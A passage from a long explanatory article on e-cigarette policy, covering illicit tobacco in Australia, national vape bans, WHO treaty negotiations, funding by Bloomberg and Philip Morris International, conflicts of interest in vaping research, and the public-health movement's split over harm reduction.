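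In September 2026 the majority on an Australian Senate committee blamed both policies. It recommended freezing tobacco duty and adopting vape rules like New Zealand's, but did not say which shops should be allowed to sell vapes. Labor and Greens senators dissented. The government prefers enforcement, and cites very early signs that customers in Queensland return to legal products when officials shut illegal shops.

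Illegal trade also makes sales figures nearly useless for measuring tobacco use. Legal tobacco consumption in Australia fell to less than a third of its 2017 level, but that figure excludes illegal sales and so overstates any fall in total consumption. Officials also disagree about the size of the illegal trade. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, an opposition report by the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, cites a tax office estimate that 25 percent of tobacco was illicit in 2023–24. For the following year, it cites estimates of 50 to 60 percent from the illicit tobacco commissioner and 69 percent from the statistics bureau. The bureau's estimate rises to 80 percent when it covers all nicotine, including vapes.

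A change in survey method can also make smoking appear to fall. In South Australia, officials replaced face-to-face interviews with phone calls, which give smoking rates about 3 percent lower, according to SAHMRI's *Smoking and vaping in South Australia* (2026).

The polling company Roy Morgan reported the opposite result in July 2025, in *Introduction of Vaping Bans Leads To Increase In Cigarette Smoking in Australia* (2025). A New Zealand vaping trade body quickly cited the figures to argue against restrictions in New Zealand (Scoop, *Roy Morgan Data Reveals Concerning Rise In Smoking Among Young Australians*). Roy Morgan then added a comment recommending a fuller set of data that included illicit tobacco. Its chief executive said the effects of vaping, illicit tobacco and the various laws would "take some time to untangle". The company's follow-up, *Cigarette Smoking in Australia* (2025),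 notes that it changed its vaping question in 2020 and again in 2023.

Finally, smoking was already falling. In Australia the daily smoking rate dropped from 19.5 percent in 2001 to 8.3 percent in 2022–23, about half a percentage point a year. At that pace it would have fallen by roughly 1.5 more points by 2025 with no new law. It actually fell by 2.7 points, so the earlier trend could account for more than half of the drop, and the vaping law is only one possible explanation for the rest.

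A better test would use the same survey to compare places with similar earlier trends after only one of them changes its law. Pharmacies sell so few of Australia's vapes that any effect of ending prescriptions would be too small to see, even with Tasmania as a seemingly natural comparison.

### Bans in India, Brazil and Vietnam

The same problems apply to countries with outright bans, some more severely. India imposed its ban before vaping became common there, so even a very low vaping rate today would not prove that the ban worked. WHO gave India's health minister an award for the ban, according to the Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* (2025). Brazil's ban is much older, and its government now promotes similar restrictions abroad.

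Vietnam's ban is less than two years old, far too recent to have affected deaths from smoking. Cigarettes kill about 84,500 smokers there each year, and secondhand smoke kills another 18,800 people. Vietnam is among the 15 countries where men smoke most. *WHO urges Vietnam to expand ban on new tobacco products* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reported in November that nicotine pouches and products with nicotine-like substances were spreading, and that WHO wanted the ban to cover them.

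Restricting one nicotine product tends to shift use to another. In Australia 8.4 percent of 18- to 24-year-olds used nicotine pouches in the past year, and in July 2026 the government closed the remaining legal routes for importing them. Extending restrictions in this way is consistent with the aim of ending nicotine use, but if the aim is to reduce deaths, it is hard to justify banning a pouch that produces no smoke while leaving cigarettes on sale.

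### What the treaty's members have decided

The tobacco treaty lets governments decide how to treat e-cigarettes. In 2014 its members invited each other to consider "prohibiting or regulating" them, whether as tobacco, medicines or consumer goods. WHO FCTC's *Electronic nicotine delivery systems and electronic non-nicotine delivery systems*, the text sent to the full meeting, set out aims such as keeping nonsmokers and young people from starting, limiting the risks to users and preventing unproven health claims. It included a request for a report on whether the devices might help people quit. In 2016 the members repeated the invitation to countries that had not yet banned e-cigarettes.

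WHO described the issue to the 2014 meeting as a dispute among "bona fide tobacco-control advocates". At their February 2024 meeting, the members put off a debate on e-cigarettes, according to *WHO FCTC Conference of Parties Adopts New Decision* (Stawiska, 2024). By 2025 they were discussing harm reduction under an agenda item about the tobacco industry's "narrative".

They met again in Geneva from November 17 to 22, 2025, and reached the item only on the fifth of six days, according to WHO FCTC's *Journal No. 6* (2025). They had two rival drafts to consider.

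Brazil, the Maldives, Panama and Thailand wanted governments to adopt comprehensive measures against nicotine addiction, "such as prohibiting or restricting" all new nicotine products. They also wanted to extend the treaty's tobacco rules to those products and to "firmly" reject the industry's harm-reduction narratives. The European Union's *Draft Decision*, a leaked negotiating position, supported their proposal but softened it so that governments would only have to consider which tobacco rules could apply to the new products.

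Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a working group to assess the evidence on harm reduction, compare it with practice in fields such as HIV and drug addiction, and report in 2027. The group would also have defined terms so that governments could tell harm reduction from industry marketing, according to Nation.Africa's *The bold dare by Saint Kitts and Nevis at COP11*, a sponsored article that favors the proposal.

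The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, a network of campaign groups, had told delegates in a brief before the meeting to oppose any such body. It argued that harm reduction in the treaty means only the treaty's existing measures, and warned of "endless definitional debates". During the meeting it gave its "Dirty Ashtray" award to Saint Kitts and Nevis and to New Zealand. It also honored Mexico, which bans vapes and has a smoking rate of 14.7 percent.

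The alliance's fear of industry influence had some basis. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) quotes Gan Quan of the health organization Vital Strategies as saying the makeup of some delegations was "a bit out of control". But the treaty already has rules for keeping the industry out, and a working group could have followed them. Without agreed definitions, governments will keep arguing over whether a given proposal is public health policy or marketing.

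The delegates could not agree on either draft, but they called for a ban on using or selling tobacco and new nicotine products on United Nations premises. They postponed the larger question to their next meeting, in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027.

### Whether poorer countries should ban vapes

Some in the precautionary camp think bans suit poorer countries best. Regulating vapes properly means licensing shops, testing liquids, checking ages and policing advertisements, which many governments already struggle to do for cigarettes. A ban is simpler because an inspector who sees a vape on a shelf knows it is illegal. It also gives companies less reason to lobby over the details of the rules.

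Supporters of vaping reply that low- and middle-income countries have the most to gain from it, because most of the world's smokers live there. *Remain vigilant against tobacco industry* gives a forecast that more than 80 percent of tobacco deaths will be in these countries by 2030. A ban on vapes leaves cigarettes as the main legal source of nicotine. Weak enforcement is also a problem for bans, since a government that cannot stop shops from selling to children will probably not stop smugglers either. Australia has far more money for enforcement than most countries and still has not stopped the smuggling.

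Price complicates this reply. Shapiro (2026) reports in *As the new Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction report shows* that disposable vapes in these countries cost on average 2.5 times as much as the cheapest cigarettes. Of the 28 countries where his organization sees the clearest signs of people replacing cigarettes with safer products, 27 are rich. Where vapes are a luxury, legal sale might attract well-off teenagers but few poor smokers.

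Vaping's overall effect on public health depends partly on how many smokers switch to it for each nonsmoker who starts. Suppose vaping does just 5 percent of the harm of smoking, and 5 percent of nonsmokers who start vaping go on to smoke. If 5 smokers switch for every 50 nonsmokers who start, the benefit and harm almost cancel out, but if 25 switch, there is a clear gain.

A ban therefore does the least harm where few smokers could afford to switch to vapes anyway. It does more harm as vapes get cheaper, or if a government raises cigarette taxes enough to make vapes the cheaper choice.

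## Who pays for the research and advocacy

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, is the largest funder of tobacco control in poorer countries and also pays for campaigns against flavored vapes in the United States. Philip Morris International, the cigarette company, has given more than $400 million to a foundation that supports harm reduction. Campaigners on both sides cite their opponents' funding as a reason not to believe them.

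| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 and 2008 | Bloomberg | $375 million | Tobacco control in poorer countries |
| December 2016 | Bloomberg | $360 million | The same |
| September 2017 | PMI | $960 million pledged over 12 years, $407 million paid by 2023 | Foundation for a Smoke-Free World |
| September 2019 | Bloomberg | $160 million over three years | American campaign against flavored vapes |
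| 2021 | Juul Labs | $51,000 | One issue of a scientific journal |
| 2023 | Bloomberg | $420 million over four years | Poorer countries ($280 million) and American teenage vaping ($140 million) |
| June 2025 | Bloomberg | $20 million | Tobacco control laws and taxes in more countries |

### Bloomberg's grants

Bloomberg's foundation has spent about $1.6 billion on tobacco control since 2005, according to Devex's *Michael Bloomberg announces new $20M fund for tobacco control*. Most of it has gone to poorer countries, largely to support tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws and advertising bans, which most supporters of e-cigarettes also want. Critics sometimes treat the whole sum as spending against vaping, which is misleading.

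The American campaign is more clearly about vaping. Bloomberg announced it with Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and called for a national ban on flavored e-cigarettes. Bloomberg Philanthropies later said it had helped pass 55 state and local flavor bans. Bloomberg also gave $9.4 million of his own money to two San Francisco campaigns for restrictions, 84 percent of the total raised in support. Tobacco companies, led by Juul Labs, spent far more but lost both votes.

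A rich donor can also spread mistakes widely. Bloomberg suggested on television that a child who vaped might lose 10 or 15 IQ points. There is no good evidence for a loss anywhere near that large.

Many of the groups that oppose vaping receive Bloomberg's money. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and The Union, a lung health organization, jointly manage his international grants. Vital Strategies, a New York affiliate of The Union, also distributes grants. The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association have received money as well. The Cancer Society used to tell smokers that switching completely to e-cigarettes was better than continuing to smoke, but later told them not to use e-cigarettes to quit. One of its officials attributed the change to the growth of vaping and the FDA's failure to regulate it. That explanation is plausible, and the grants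 alone don't disprove it.

Bloomberg is also close to WHO, which made him its global ambassador for noncommunicable diseases and injuries. WHO is a partner in his tobacco program, and the CDC Foundation's *Bloomberg Philanthropies Commits $360M in Tobacco Control Support* describes the program's work helping WHO and the CDC run national tobacco surveys. These ties give Bloomberg access, but they don't show that he determined WHO's position on vaping. The tobacco treaty's members had already invited governments to consider prohibiting e-cigarettes in 2014, five years before his American campaign.

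### The Philippine inquiry

The most detailed complaint about Bloomberg's influence abroad comes from the Philippines. In October 2020 the country's Food and Drug Administration held online consultations on rules for vapes and heated tobacco. Legislators who took part discovered that Bloomberg was one of the agency's donors, one of them told ABS-CBN in *The controversial legislative journey of the vape bill*. A House of Representatives committee held hearings in March and June 2021 and drafted a report.

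In December 2016 Vital Strategies agreed to give the agency up to $150,430 to strengthen its tobacco regulation. According to *Emasculating the FDA* (Valderama 2022), the agency spent about 3.5 million pesos, nearly half the grant, on temporary staff and returned 1.6 million. The staff studied research and other countries' rules, and officials used this work to write the regulation that the health department issued on December 1, 2020.

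Legislators objected that the money came from organizations that had recommended banning e-cigarettes in countries like theirs. Agency officials replied that the law let them accept grants, and that they did not regulate the donor. They said the grant only required them to develop a regulatory system, and that they had rejected campaigners' calls for a total ban. An assistant commissioner at the civil service commission, which had itself received a Bloomberg grant, told the committee that nobody had broken the law, though it would have been illegal for a donor to interfere directly in writing the rules.

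The committee called the agency's request for the money "questionable" and criticized officials for not disclosing the grant until legislators asked. It said the officials might be liable under anti-corruption and ethics laws, and recommended that regulators take no foreign private grants without registration and disclosure. The committee's report is an unnumbered draft, so these may not be the House's final conclusions.

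Some of the legislators also had conflicts of interest. Deogracias Victor Savellano, who co-sponsored the inquiry, represented a tobacco-growing province and said it was his job to protect its farmers. Valderama reported that some of those who questioned the agency had gone on sponsored trips to tobacco industry facilities in Europe. In May 2021 the House approved a bill to move vape regulation from the agency to the trade department. Valderama's article, too, had a funder with a stake in the dispute. The Union paid for it on behalf of STOP, a tobacco industry watchdog that Bloomberg funds.

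The committee was right that the agency should have disclosed the grant at the start of the consultation. A regulator that pays its researchers with an advocacy group's money gives companies a fair reason to doubt its neutrality. But the inquiry did not show that the grant changed the rules. Officials chose regulation over the ban that campaigners wanted, and the health department had already classed e-cigarettes as pharmaceutical products in a 2014 order. One legislator said the department had received $192,000 from Bloomberg around that time, but an agency official said the order was written without outside funding.

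### Philip Morris International's foundation

PMI created the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped develop the tobacco treaty at WHO, and many former colleagues broke with him over the new job. PMI ended the funding agreement in 2023 with final payments of $140 million, according to TobaccoTactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*. Cliff Douglas, a former American Cancer Society official, then ran the foundation until June 2025. It changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024.

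The foundation says it no longer seeks or accepts money from companies that make tobacco or nonmedicinal nicotine products, though its bylaws don't forbid such funding. It is still funded mainly by investments bought with PMI's money, and had $115.4 million in assets at the end of 2025. WHO refuses to work with the foundation and advises governments to do the same. In *Name Change Doesn't Change the Facts* (2024), the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids said the foundation's work remained fully aligned with PMI's interests.

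PMI has less power over the foundation now that it cannot withhold the next payment. Truth Initiative's endowment also came from cigarette companies, and few people criticize it for that. But a legal settlement forced those companies to pay, whereas PMI chose to create its foundation and set the original terms.

The foundation's current advice to the public is mostly accurate. Global Action to End Smoking's *Are e-cigarettes safe?* tells smokers that switching completely can lower their risk, and tells people who have never used nicotine not to start. But it says EVALI ended once illicit sales stopped, though health groups were still reporting new cases in 2021.

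### JUUL's journal issue

In 2021 Juul Labs paid the American Journal of Health Behavior to devote its May–June issue to studies of JUUL. The company was then waiting for the FDA to decide whether its products could stay on sale. The issue contained 11 studies that Juul had funded, all favorable to vaping. Three members of the journal's editorial board resigned, and the editor retired shortly after the issue came out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In a fight for survival, Juul funds pro-vaping studies* (2021).

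Juul disclosed its role. Salon's *Shades of Big Tobacco* (2021) noted that the conflict-of-interest statements identified 18 authors as company employees. Glantz's *Can you believe the papers in the AJHB issue Juul financed* (2021) said that employees of Juul or its consultancy, Pinney Associates, wrote all but one of the issue's 13 papers. Juul replied that the editors had rejected one of its papers, according to Techdirt's *Juul Rented A Scientific Journal For a Month To Spread Glorified Marketing* (2021). One rejection is some evidence of real review, but editors who depend on a company to fill and pay for an entire issue have a strong reason to accept most of what it sends.

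### Who funds the advocates

Many organizations that publish news and analysis about vaping have funders with a position on it. TobaccoTactics reports in detail on the harm-reduction side's funding, notably in *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, but it receives support from Bloomberg through STOP.

| Organization | Camp | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | Precautionary | Bloomberg |
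| American Lung Association | Precautionary | Grants from Bloomberg, directly or through the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids |
| TobaccoTactics | Precautionary | Bloomberg, through STOP |
| Filter | Harm reduction | $127,308 from PMI's former foundation in 2024, and earlier grants from Juul Labs |
| Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction | Harm reduction | PMI's former foundation, through the publisher, Knowledge-Action-Change |
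| Clearing the Air | Harm reduction | Consumer Choice Center, which has taken tobacco industry money |
| World Vapers' Alliance | Harm reduction | Consumer Choice Center and, reportedly, British American Tobacco |

Knowledge-Action-Change also awards scholarships. In *Smoking Cessation Inertia in Diabetes Care* (2026), Yusuff Adebayo Adebisi declared that he had received one. His co-author Riccardo Polosa, who had served on the panel behind the 95 percent estimate, declared grants from the foundation itself. A reader would have to trace Adebisi's scholarship through two organizations to find PMI, and the funding for Valderama's article through The Union and STOP to find Bloomberg.

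### Whether funding predicts conclusions

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction* (Hendlin, Vora and colleagues, 2019) examined 826 journal articles published between 1992 and 2016. Two people rated each article's position, and a research assistant who had not seen its contents recorded its funding.

| Source of funding or affiliation | Articles supporting harm reduction (percent) |
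|---|---|
| E-cigarette industry | 95 |
| Tobacco industry | 88 |
| Pharmaceutical industry | 72 |
| No industry | 41 |

About 61 percent of the articles Hendlin and colleagues studied were letters, commentaries and other pieces that reported no new research, so the study mostly shows which side people argued for, not whether funding changed their data. It also did not judge the quality of the articles or examine money from charities such as Bloomberg's.

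*The fallacy of science is science* found that articles declaring a tobacco industry conflict had about 30 times the odds of a result favorable to vaping (plausible range 10 to 91). Those declaring a pharmaceutical conflict had 2.9 times the odds. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* found that 37 percent of 404 publications had no disclosure statement, so readers could not tell whether there was a conflict.

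Companies may influence what researchers conclude, or they may fund researchers who already agree with them. The pharmaceutical results suggest that the second explanation matters. Drug companies sell patches and gum, which compete with e-cigarettes, so a simple financial motive should make the researchers they fund less favorable to vaping, not more. Specialists who treat smokers may be more likely both to work with drug companies and to sympathize with harm reduction.

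Positions on e-cigarettes also reflect national outlook. In the study by Hendlin and colleagues, 65 percent of British articles supported harm reduction, compared with 35 percent of American ones. *The fallacy of science is science* found that articles published in England had 2.4 times the odds of a favorable result, an association nearly as strong as the one with drug company funding.

A favorable result is weaker evidence when a company paid for the study. Suppose independent studies favor a product 80 percent of the time if it works and 20 percent of the time if it does not. A favorable result then multiplies the odds that the product works by four. If company-funded studies favor it 98 percent of the time when it works and 90 percent when it does not, a favorable result raises those odds by only about 9 percent, while an unfavorable one cuts them to a fifth of what they were.

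Where there are enough independent studies, a better check is to see whether the findings hold without the industry-funded ones. The Cochrane review's findings on quitting held up without those studies, so industry money cannot explain them.

### The retracted heart-attack study

Research without industry money can also be badly flawed. In June 2019 the Journal of the American Heart Association published a US government-funded study by Dharma Bhatta and Stanton Glantz, which concluded that vaping doubled the risk of a heart attack (HealthDay, 2020). They declared no relevant financial interests. The journal retracted the paper on February 18, 2020.

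The study used a national survey that asked people whether they vaped and whether they had ever had a heart attack. Brad Rodu, the harm-reduction advocate who had reviewed the evidence on snus, found that most of the vapers' heart attacks had happened before they started vaping, so vaping could not have caused those attacks.

*Journal of American Heart Association caves to pressure from e-cig interests*, a UCSF post by Glantz, reproduces the retraction notice for his paper with Bhatta. Peer reviewers had asked whether the heart attacks came before or after vaping, but the editors accepted the paper without checking that the researchers had done the requested analysis. The editors asked for it again after publication. Bhatta and Glantz missed the deadline because they had lost access to the restricted data, after publishing some sample sizes without permission. The editors concluded that the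 study's conclusion might be unreliable, but did not accuse the researchers of misconduct.

Glantz replied that the paper already included an analysis limited to heart attacks from 2007 onward, when e-cigarettes reached the American market. Its estimates were similar but no longer statistically significant, and it would still count someone who had a heart attack in 2009 and began vaping in 2012. Glantz also said that the paper never claimed vaping caused heart attacks. Yet the paper advised against promoting e-cigarettes as "a less risky alternative" to smoking (Dobkowski, 2019, *Paper on e-cigarette use and MI risk retracted*), which makes little sense unless vaping is causing harm.

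Rodu had a financial conflict that Bhatta and Glantz lacked. Tobacco companies, including Altria, British American Tobacco and the snus maker Swedish Match, had supported his work through grants to his university since 2005. His criticism about timing was still correct. His own reanalysis was less convincing because, by Glantz's account, it implied that occasional vaping cut the risk of a heart attack more than fivefold.

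Harm-reduction researchers have had a paper retracted too. In 2023 BMC Public Health retracted a study by four employees of Pinney Associates that modeled how American smoking changed as vaping spread. According to *Retraction Note* (Foxon, Selya and colleagues, 2023), the editors lost confidence in the study because it assumed, contrary to the available data, that nobody vaped in 2010. All four researchers disagreed with the retraction.

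### How funding became a test of credibility

Some journals refuse studies funded by tobacco companies, and a few also refuse researchers who have taken the industry's money for other work. Their editors argue that peer reviewers often cannot detect misconduct and that publication gives the companies undeserved credibility. Other editors prefer to publish such work with full disclosure. Myers favors refusal and said that tobacco-funded research "cannot be treated as a credible source of science or evidence," according to a George Washington University page on the JUUL issue.

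The history of light cigarettes justifies suspicion of industry-funded research, but manufacturers have to pay for much of the e-cigarette evidence that the FDA reviews. If journals won't publish it, regulators will see studies that other scientists cannot easily check. Publishing the data and analysis plans along with the results would probably do more good than a ban on industry-funded papers.

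Exclusion under Article 5.3 has been similarly uneven. At the November 2025 treaty conference in Geneva, officials did not admit a Brazilian group of politicians and tobacco trade representatives. Yet PMI and British American Tobacco had attended a meeting in Honduras where the government sought to coordinate its position for the same conference. The World Vapers' Alliance complained that the treaty process ignored consumers, but its industry funding makes it a poor representative of vapers, most of whom have no tie to any company.

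Philippine officials enforced a government circular against industry interference so strictly that they obstructed useful help. During the pandemic, the health department held back 373 respirators because they came from a group with tobacco interests. The civil service commission eventually said hospitals could use them.

People on both sides have also made accusations that went beyond the evidence. Sixteen researchers wrote to the heart journal in support of Rodu's criticism and declared no competing interests with the tobacco or e-cigarette industries. Glantz pointed out that two of them, David Abrams and Raymond Niaura, advised PMI's foundation, which they should have disclosed. But Glantz also blamed the retraction on "e-cig interests" in his headline, and he offered no evidence of industry ties for the other 14, who included Kenneth Warner, a founding board member of Truth Initiative.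 In the Philippines, some legislators insinuated that officials had pocketed part of the grant, though the agency's head said government auditors had made no adverse findings.

### Whether the two kinds of money are alike

PMI and Juul Labs can make more money if people believe vaping is safe or governments relax their rules. Bloomberg does not appear to profit from flavor bans. One Philippine legislator wanted the committee to make sure Bloomberg had no business that competed with e-cigarettes, and the committee identified none in its report. This difference justifies stricter scrutiny of industry money.

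Bloomberg and his grantees have a prior commitment. A charity that has campaigned for years for flavor bans would be embarrassed to admit that the bans led some people back to cigarettes, and admitting this might risk its next grant. Researchers who favor harm reduction can be just as committed. In *Survey of smokers' reasons for not switching to safer sources of nicotine*, Heavner, Rosenberg and Phillips declared their wish to promote harm reduction as their "actual substantial interest", and said that some people mistakenly saw private funding as the only real conflict. They were right that belief can bias research, but wrong to play down the money, since a smokeless tobacco company partly funded their group.

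Funders can also affect a debate by deciding which work gets done. Bloomberg committed $300 million over seven years to the American campaign against youth vaping, or about $43 million a year. PMI paid its foundation about $58 million a year from 2017 to 2023. These annual sums are similar, though cigarette companies also spend heavily on their own research, lobbying and marketing.

Independent money for harm reduction is much scarcer. Ethan Nadelmann, founder of the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for drug reform, said around 2021 that there was essentially no philanthropic funding for harm reduction. Groups that support vaping often have to choose between staying small and taking money that makes many people in public health unwilling to listen to them. Public funding is an alternative, as with the English reviews of e-cigarettes, but few governments have paid for work on that scale.

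Journals could reduce the imbalance by requiring authors to disclose grants from advocacy funders as well as from companies. Researchers could then repeat the study by Hendlin and colleagues, treating Bloomberg's grantees as a separate group and including only articles that report new data. If those grantees found harm much more often than government-funded researchers studying the same questions, readers would have reason to discount their findings too.

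## How the tobacco control movement handled the disagreement

Tobacco control researchers had discussed harm reduction at conferences for nearly 20 years before it divided them in public. In the spring of 2014, leaked documents suggested that WHO would treat e-cigarettes as a threat equal to cigarettes at the treaty meeting in Moscow that October. Two groups of experts then sent letters, three weeks apart, urging WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, to do nearly opposite things.

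### The letters to WHO

The May letter, *Statement from specialists in nicotine science and public health policy* (2014), had 53 signatories from 18 countries, including Kenneth Warner, Ann McNeill, Peter Hajek, David Nutt and Derek Yach. They asked Chan to make harm reduction part of tobacco policy. They wanted rules and taxes to reflect each product's risk, and international targets to be based on smoking instead of nicotine use. They wrote that the new products might save hundreds of millions of lives, but did not explain how they arrived at that number.

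The June letter had 129 signatories from 31 countries, including Simon Capewell, Martin McKee and Simon Chapman. Glantz (2014) published the text in *129 public health and medical authorities from 31 countries write WHO DG*. The signatories urged WHO to continue its cautious approach and to make manufacturers prove that e-cigarettes were safe and effective. They reminded Chan that health officials had endorsed filters and low-tar cigarettes before seeing evidence that these worked. They also wrote that tobacco companies would set dates to stop selling cigarettes if they really wanted to reduce harm.

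WHO gave its own view on July 21 in a report for the Moscow meeting, WHO's *Electronic nicotine delivery systems* (2014).

| Question | May letter | June letter | WHO report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does vaping help smokers quit? | It can effectively replace cigarettes | Smokers who vape are less likely to quit | Too little evidence, but it probably helps some |
| Does it lead teenagers to smoke? | No credible evidence | Youth vaping is growing fast, including among those who never smoked | Evidence cannot confirm it or rule it out |
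| Does it harm bystanders? | No evidence of material risk | The aerosol contains toxic substances that harm health | Bystanders inhale some toxicants, but fewer than from smoke |
| What should happen to advertising? | Allow it to smokers | Regulate it and ban unproven claims | Restrict it |
| Who decides on indoor vaping? | Owners of the premises | Governments should protect bystanders | Governments should end it until makers prove the aerosol harmless |

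Both groups overstated their evidence. The 53 signatories had reason to doubt the gateway hypothesis in 2014, when hardly any research had followed teenage vapers over time, but they cited no studies. The 129 signatories cited dozens and sometimes misread them. For example, they cited a survey in which 80 percent of smokers who tried to quit with e-cigarettes failed, compared with 84.6 percent of those who tried without help. That result favors e-cigarettes, because 20 percent succeeded with them and 15.4 percent succeeded without help.

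The two letters also differed over whose risk matters, the question Fairchild, Bayer and Green asked about Britain and America. The 53 signatories of one letter compared vaping with smoking, so they thought even uncertain evidence of a benefit was enough to act on. The 129 signatories of the other mostly compared vaping with using no nicotine, so they wanted proof of safety first. Judging by their job titles, at least 14 of the 129 specialized in child health, and none of the 53 did.

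The May signatories also made their own precautionary argument, that regulators should avoid any measure that might prolong smoking. The June signatories never discussed how many smokers might die if restrictions kept them from switching. Regulators cannot weigh the danger of allowing a product against the danger of withholding it if they consider only the first.

WHO agreed with the May letter on several facts. It thought that vapers were very likely exposed to fewer toxicants than smokers, saw a possible role for e-cigarettes when other treatments had failed, and noted that British smoking was still falling as vaping grew. But it recommended most of what the 129 wanted, and added a ban on fruit and candy flavors until evidence showed that they did not attract minors. In its August announcement, which PAHO's *Report on regulation of e-cigarettes* (2014) reproduces, WHO emphasized the limits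 on advertising and indoor vaping. WHO also interpreted Article 5.2(b) to mean that medicinal use of nicotine was acceptable under the treaty but recreational use was not, so even a very safe e-cigarette could be acceptable only as a medicine.

In Moscow the treaty's members agreed on text inviting governments to consider "prohibiting or regulating" e-cigarettes, and people on opposite sides called it a victory. In *WHO FCTC Conference of Parties urges regulation, including bans, of e-cigs*, Glantz (2014) wrote that the meeting had resisted pressure from e-cigarette enthusiasts. In an internal Philip Morris International (PMI) email, Koddermann (2014) congratulated colleagues because the text met the company's objectives. PMI had wanted no recommendation to ban e-cigarettes or regulate them like cigarettes, and no working group to write guidelines. Both descriptions were partly right, since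 the wording let each government decide its own policy.

### How the argument became personal

Critics of the May letter soon focused on who was behind it. Glantz (2014), in *Some Comments on the May 26 letter from public health specialists*, identified its organizer as Clive Bates, a consultant who had once run ASH. McKee (2014), in *Electronic cigarettes*, complained that a public relations firm had run a "slick campaign" to publicize the letter. Both also objected that the letter lacked references, a fair criticism because people who appeal to science should cite evidence. The complaint about publicity had no bearing on whether the letter was right.

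The other side could be harsh too. That summer McNeill, Hajek and four other signatories of the May letter attacked an evidence review that Glantz and two colleagues had prepared for WHO. In *Response to McNeill et al criticism of the report we prepared*, Glantz (2014) called their critique "blistering" and said its tone had surprised him.

In June 2015 the BMJ published an investigation of the split, *Why e-cigarettes are dividing the public health community* (Gornall, 2015). It opened with Deborah Arnott, the head of ASH, sharing a platform in California with the chief medical officer of British American Tobacco's e-cigarette company. The journal's summary, published by Medical Xpress, described one side as people who thought it was time to work with the industry. Some did, but many wanted smokers to have e-cigarettes and still distrusted the companies. ASH, for example, welcomed a nicotine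 inhaler from British American Tobacco because it had met the standards for medicines. In *Author's reply to Brown* (2015), Gornall told a critic that the aim had been to show how divided the debate was.

Each side continued to use dismissive labels for the other. In an NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH in November 2025, Michael Cummings, a researcher at the Medical University of South Carolina, said that many people in tobacco control had shunned him for wanting a debate about e-cigarettes. He said opponents had called researchers like him "shills" for the cigarette companies, though he had testified against those companies in court more than 200 times. On the harm-reduction side, Filter's article *Can the US Tobacco Control Debate Ever Find Common Ground?* calls for dialogue but refers to "anti-vaping crusaders."

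The best-known outcast is Derek Yach, the former WHO official who became the first president of PMI's foundation. "I'm excommunicated," he told NPR. Yach had come to believe that he had missed perhaps the greatest opportunity to save lives, because WHO's only message to smokers had been to quit. Tobacco control had rejected the industry's money long before e-cigarettes, so his estrangement does not show that the movement expelled people for their opinions. Cummings, whom NPR described as independent of the industry, is a better example of that, if his account is accurate.

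Less prominent people became cautious. One health service official in Scotland, interviewed by Smith and colleagues, said they would normally have consulted academics but avoided it because asking one for advice would look like choosing a side. Another interviewee said that some participants "almost feel bullied into silence".

### What Scottish health organizations agreed on

Weishaar and colleagues checked whether the disagreement was as deep as it felt by counting the positions of the 90 health organizations that responded to Scottish consultations on new vaping rules in 2014 and 2015. The organizations not counted in a given row below gave no clear view on that issue.

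| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchase age of 18 | 84 | 1 |
| Ban on sales from vending machines | 80 | 0 |
| Regulation of advertising | 76 | 4 |
| Ban on advertising in shops | 49 | 14 |
| Ban on vaping in enclosed public places | 54 | 11 |

None of these proposals split the organizations evenly, but the researchers' 18 interviewees from health organizations described a bitterly divided movement. One remembered no attempt even to draft a joint statement. In the submissions, organizations of health professionals were as likely as others to want strict rules, although some interviewees thought that people who treated smokers were more likely to favor e-cigarettes.

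Counting organizations probably understates the dispute, because a few influential dissenters can divide a movement. The London-based ASH, one of the best-connected groups, was among the four that opposed regulating advertising, and none of the three ASH organizations in Britain supported the ban on vaping in public places. The government had also asked mainly about restrictions. It did not ask whether doctors should recommend e-cigarettes to smokers, a question that might have split the organizations more evenly.

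Weishaar and colleagues thought the organizations had missed a chance to campaign together for age limits and advertising rules. The missed chance does not seem to have mattered much in this case, because the Scottish Parliament passed a law in March 2016 that included both.

### How each side used evidence

Hawkins and Ettelt (2019), in *The Strategic Use of Evidence*, studied the same kind of dispute across the United Kingdom. They concluded that research was unlikely to settle it because the camps were asking different questions. Supporters of e-cigarettes looked for studies comparing vaping with smoking, while opponents looked for signs that vaping led teenagers to smoke, made smoking seem normal again or let tobacco companies back into policymaking. Each side could therefore cite real findings that did not address the other's concerns.

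Smith and colleagues found much the same among people with firm positions. One academic said of choosing evidence to fit an argument, "We're all guilty of it to some degree." A pharmacists' representative described searching for "golden nuggets" that would support what the organization already wanted to say. Where there was no evidence, some organizations concluded that restrictions were unjustified and others that they were essential.

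A few participants in the dispute misreported research. Totally Wicked, a vape company, told officials that university researchers had found no correlation between e-cigarette advertising and children's vaping, but the researchers had interviewed young people and had not tested for a correlation. More often, people on each side called their own view the scientific one and their opponents biased or unqualified. Smith and colleagues found that these judgments depended heavily on whom people knew and trusted.

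Smith and colleagues were still more hopeful than Hawkins and Ettelt, because most of their interviewees had no firm position and said that new evidence could change their minds. When the researchers went back to some of the organizations in 2019 and 2020, the argument had calmed down. A couple of health organizations had moved closer to harm reduction, but interviewees attributed the calm mainly to the government having made its decisions, which left less to fight over. Smith and colleagues thought the lull was probably temporary, because Britain would be able to rewrite its rules after leaving the European Union.

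### Attempts at common ground

The first notable attempt to reconcile the two sides came within months. Coral Gartner had signed the May letter and Ruth Malone, the editor of the journal Tobacco Control, had signed the June one. In *Duelling letters*, they wrote that both had felt pressed to choose between positions they did not fully share. They listed points on which most signatories probably agreed, including quality standards, advertising limits and a ban on sales to minors. They also proposed that anyone who suggested looser rules for e-cigarettes should have to suggest tighter rules for cigarettes, or even an end to their sale.

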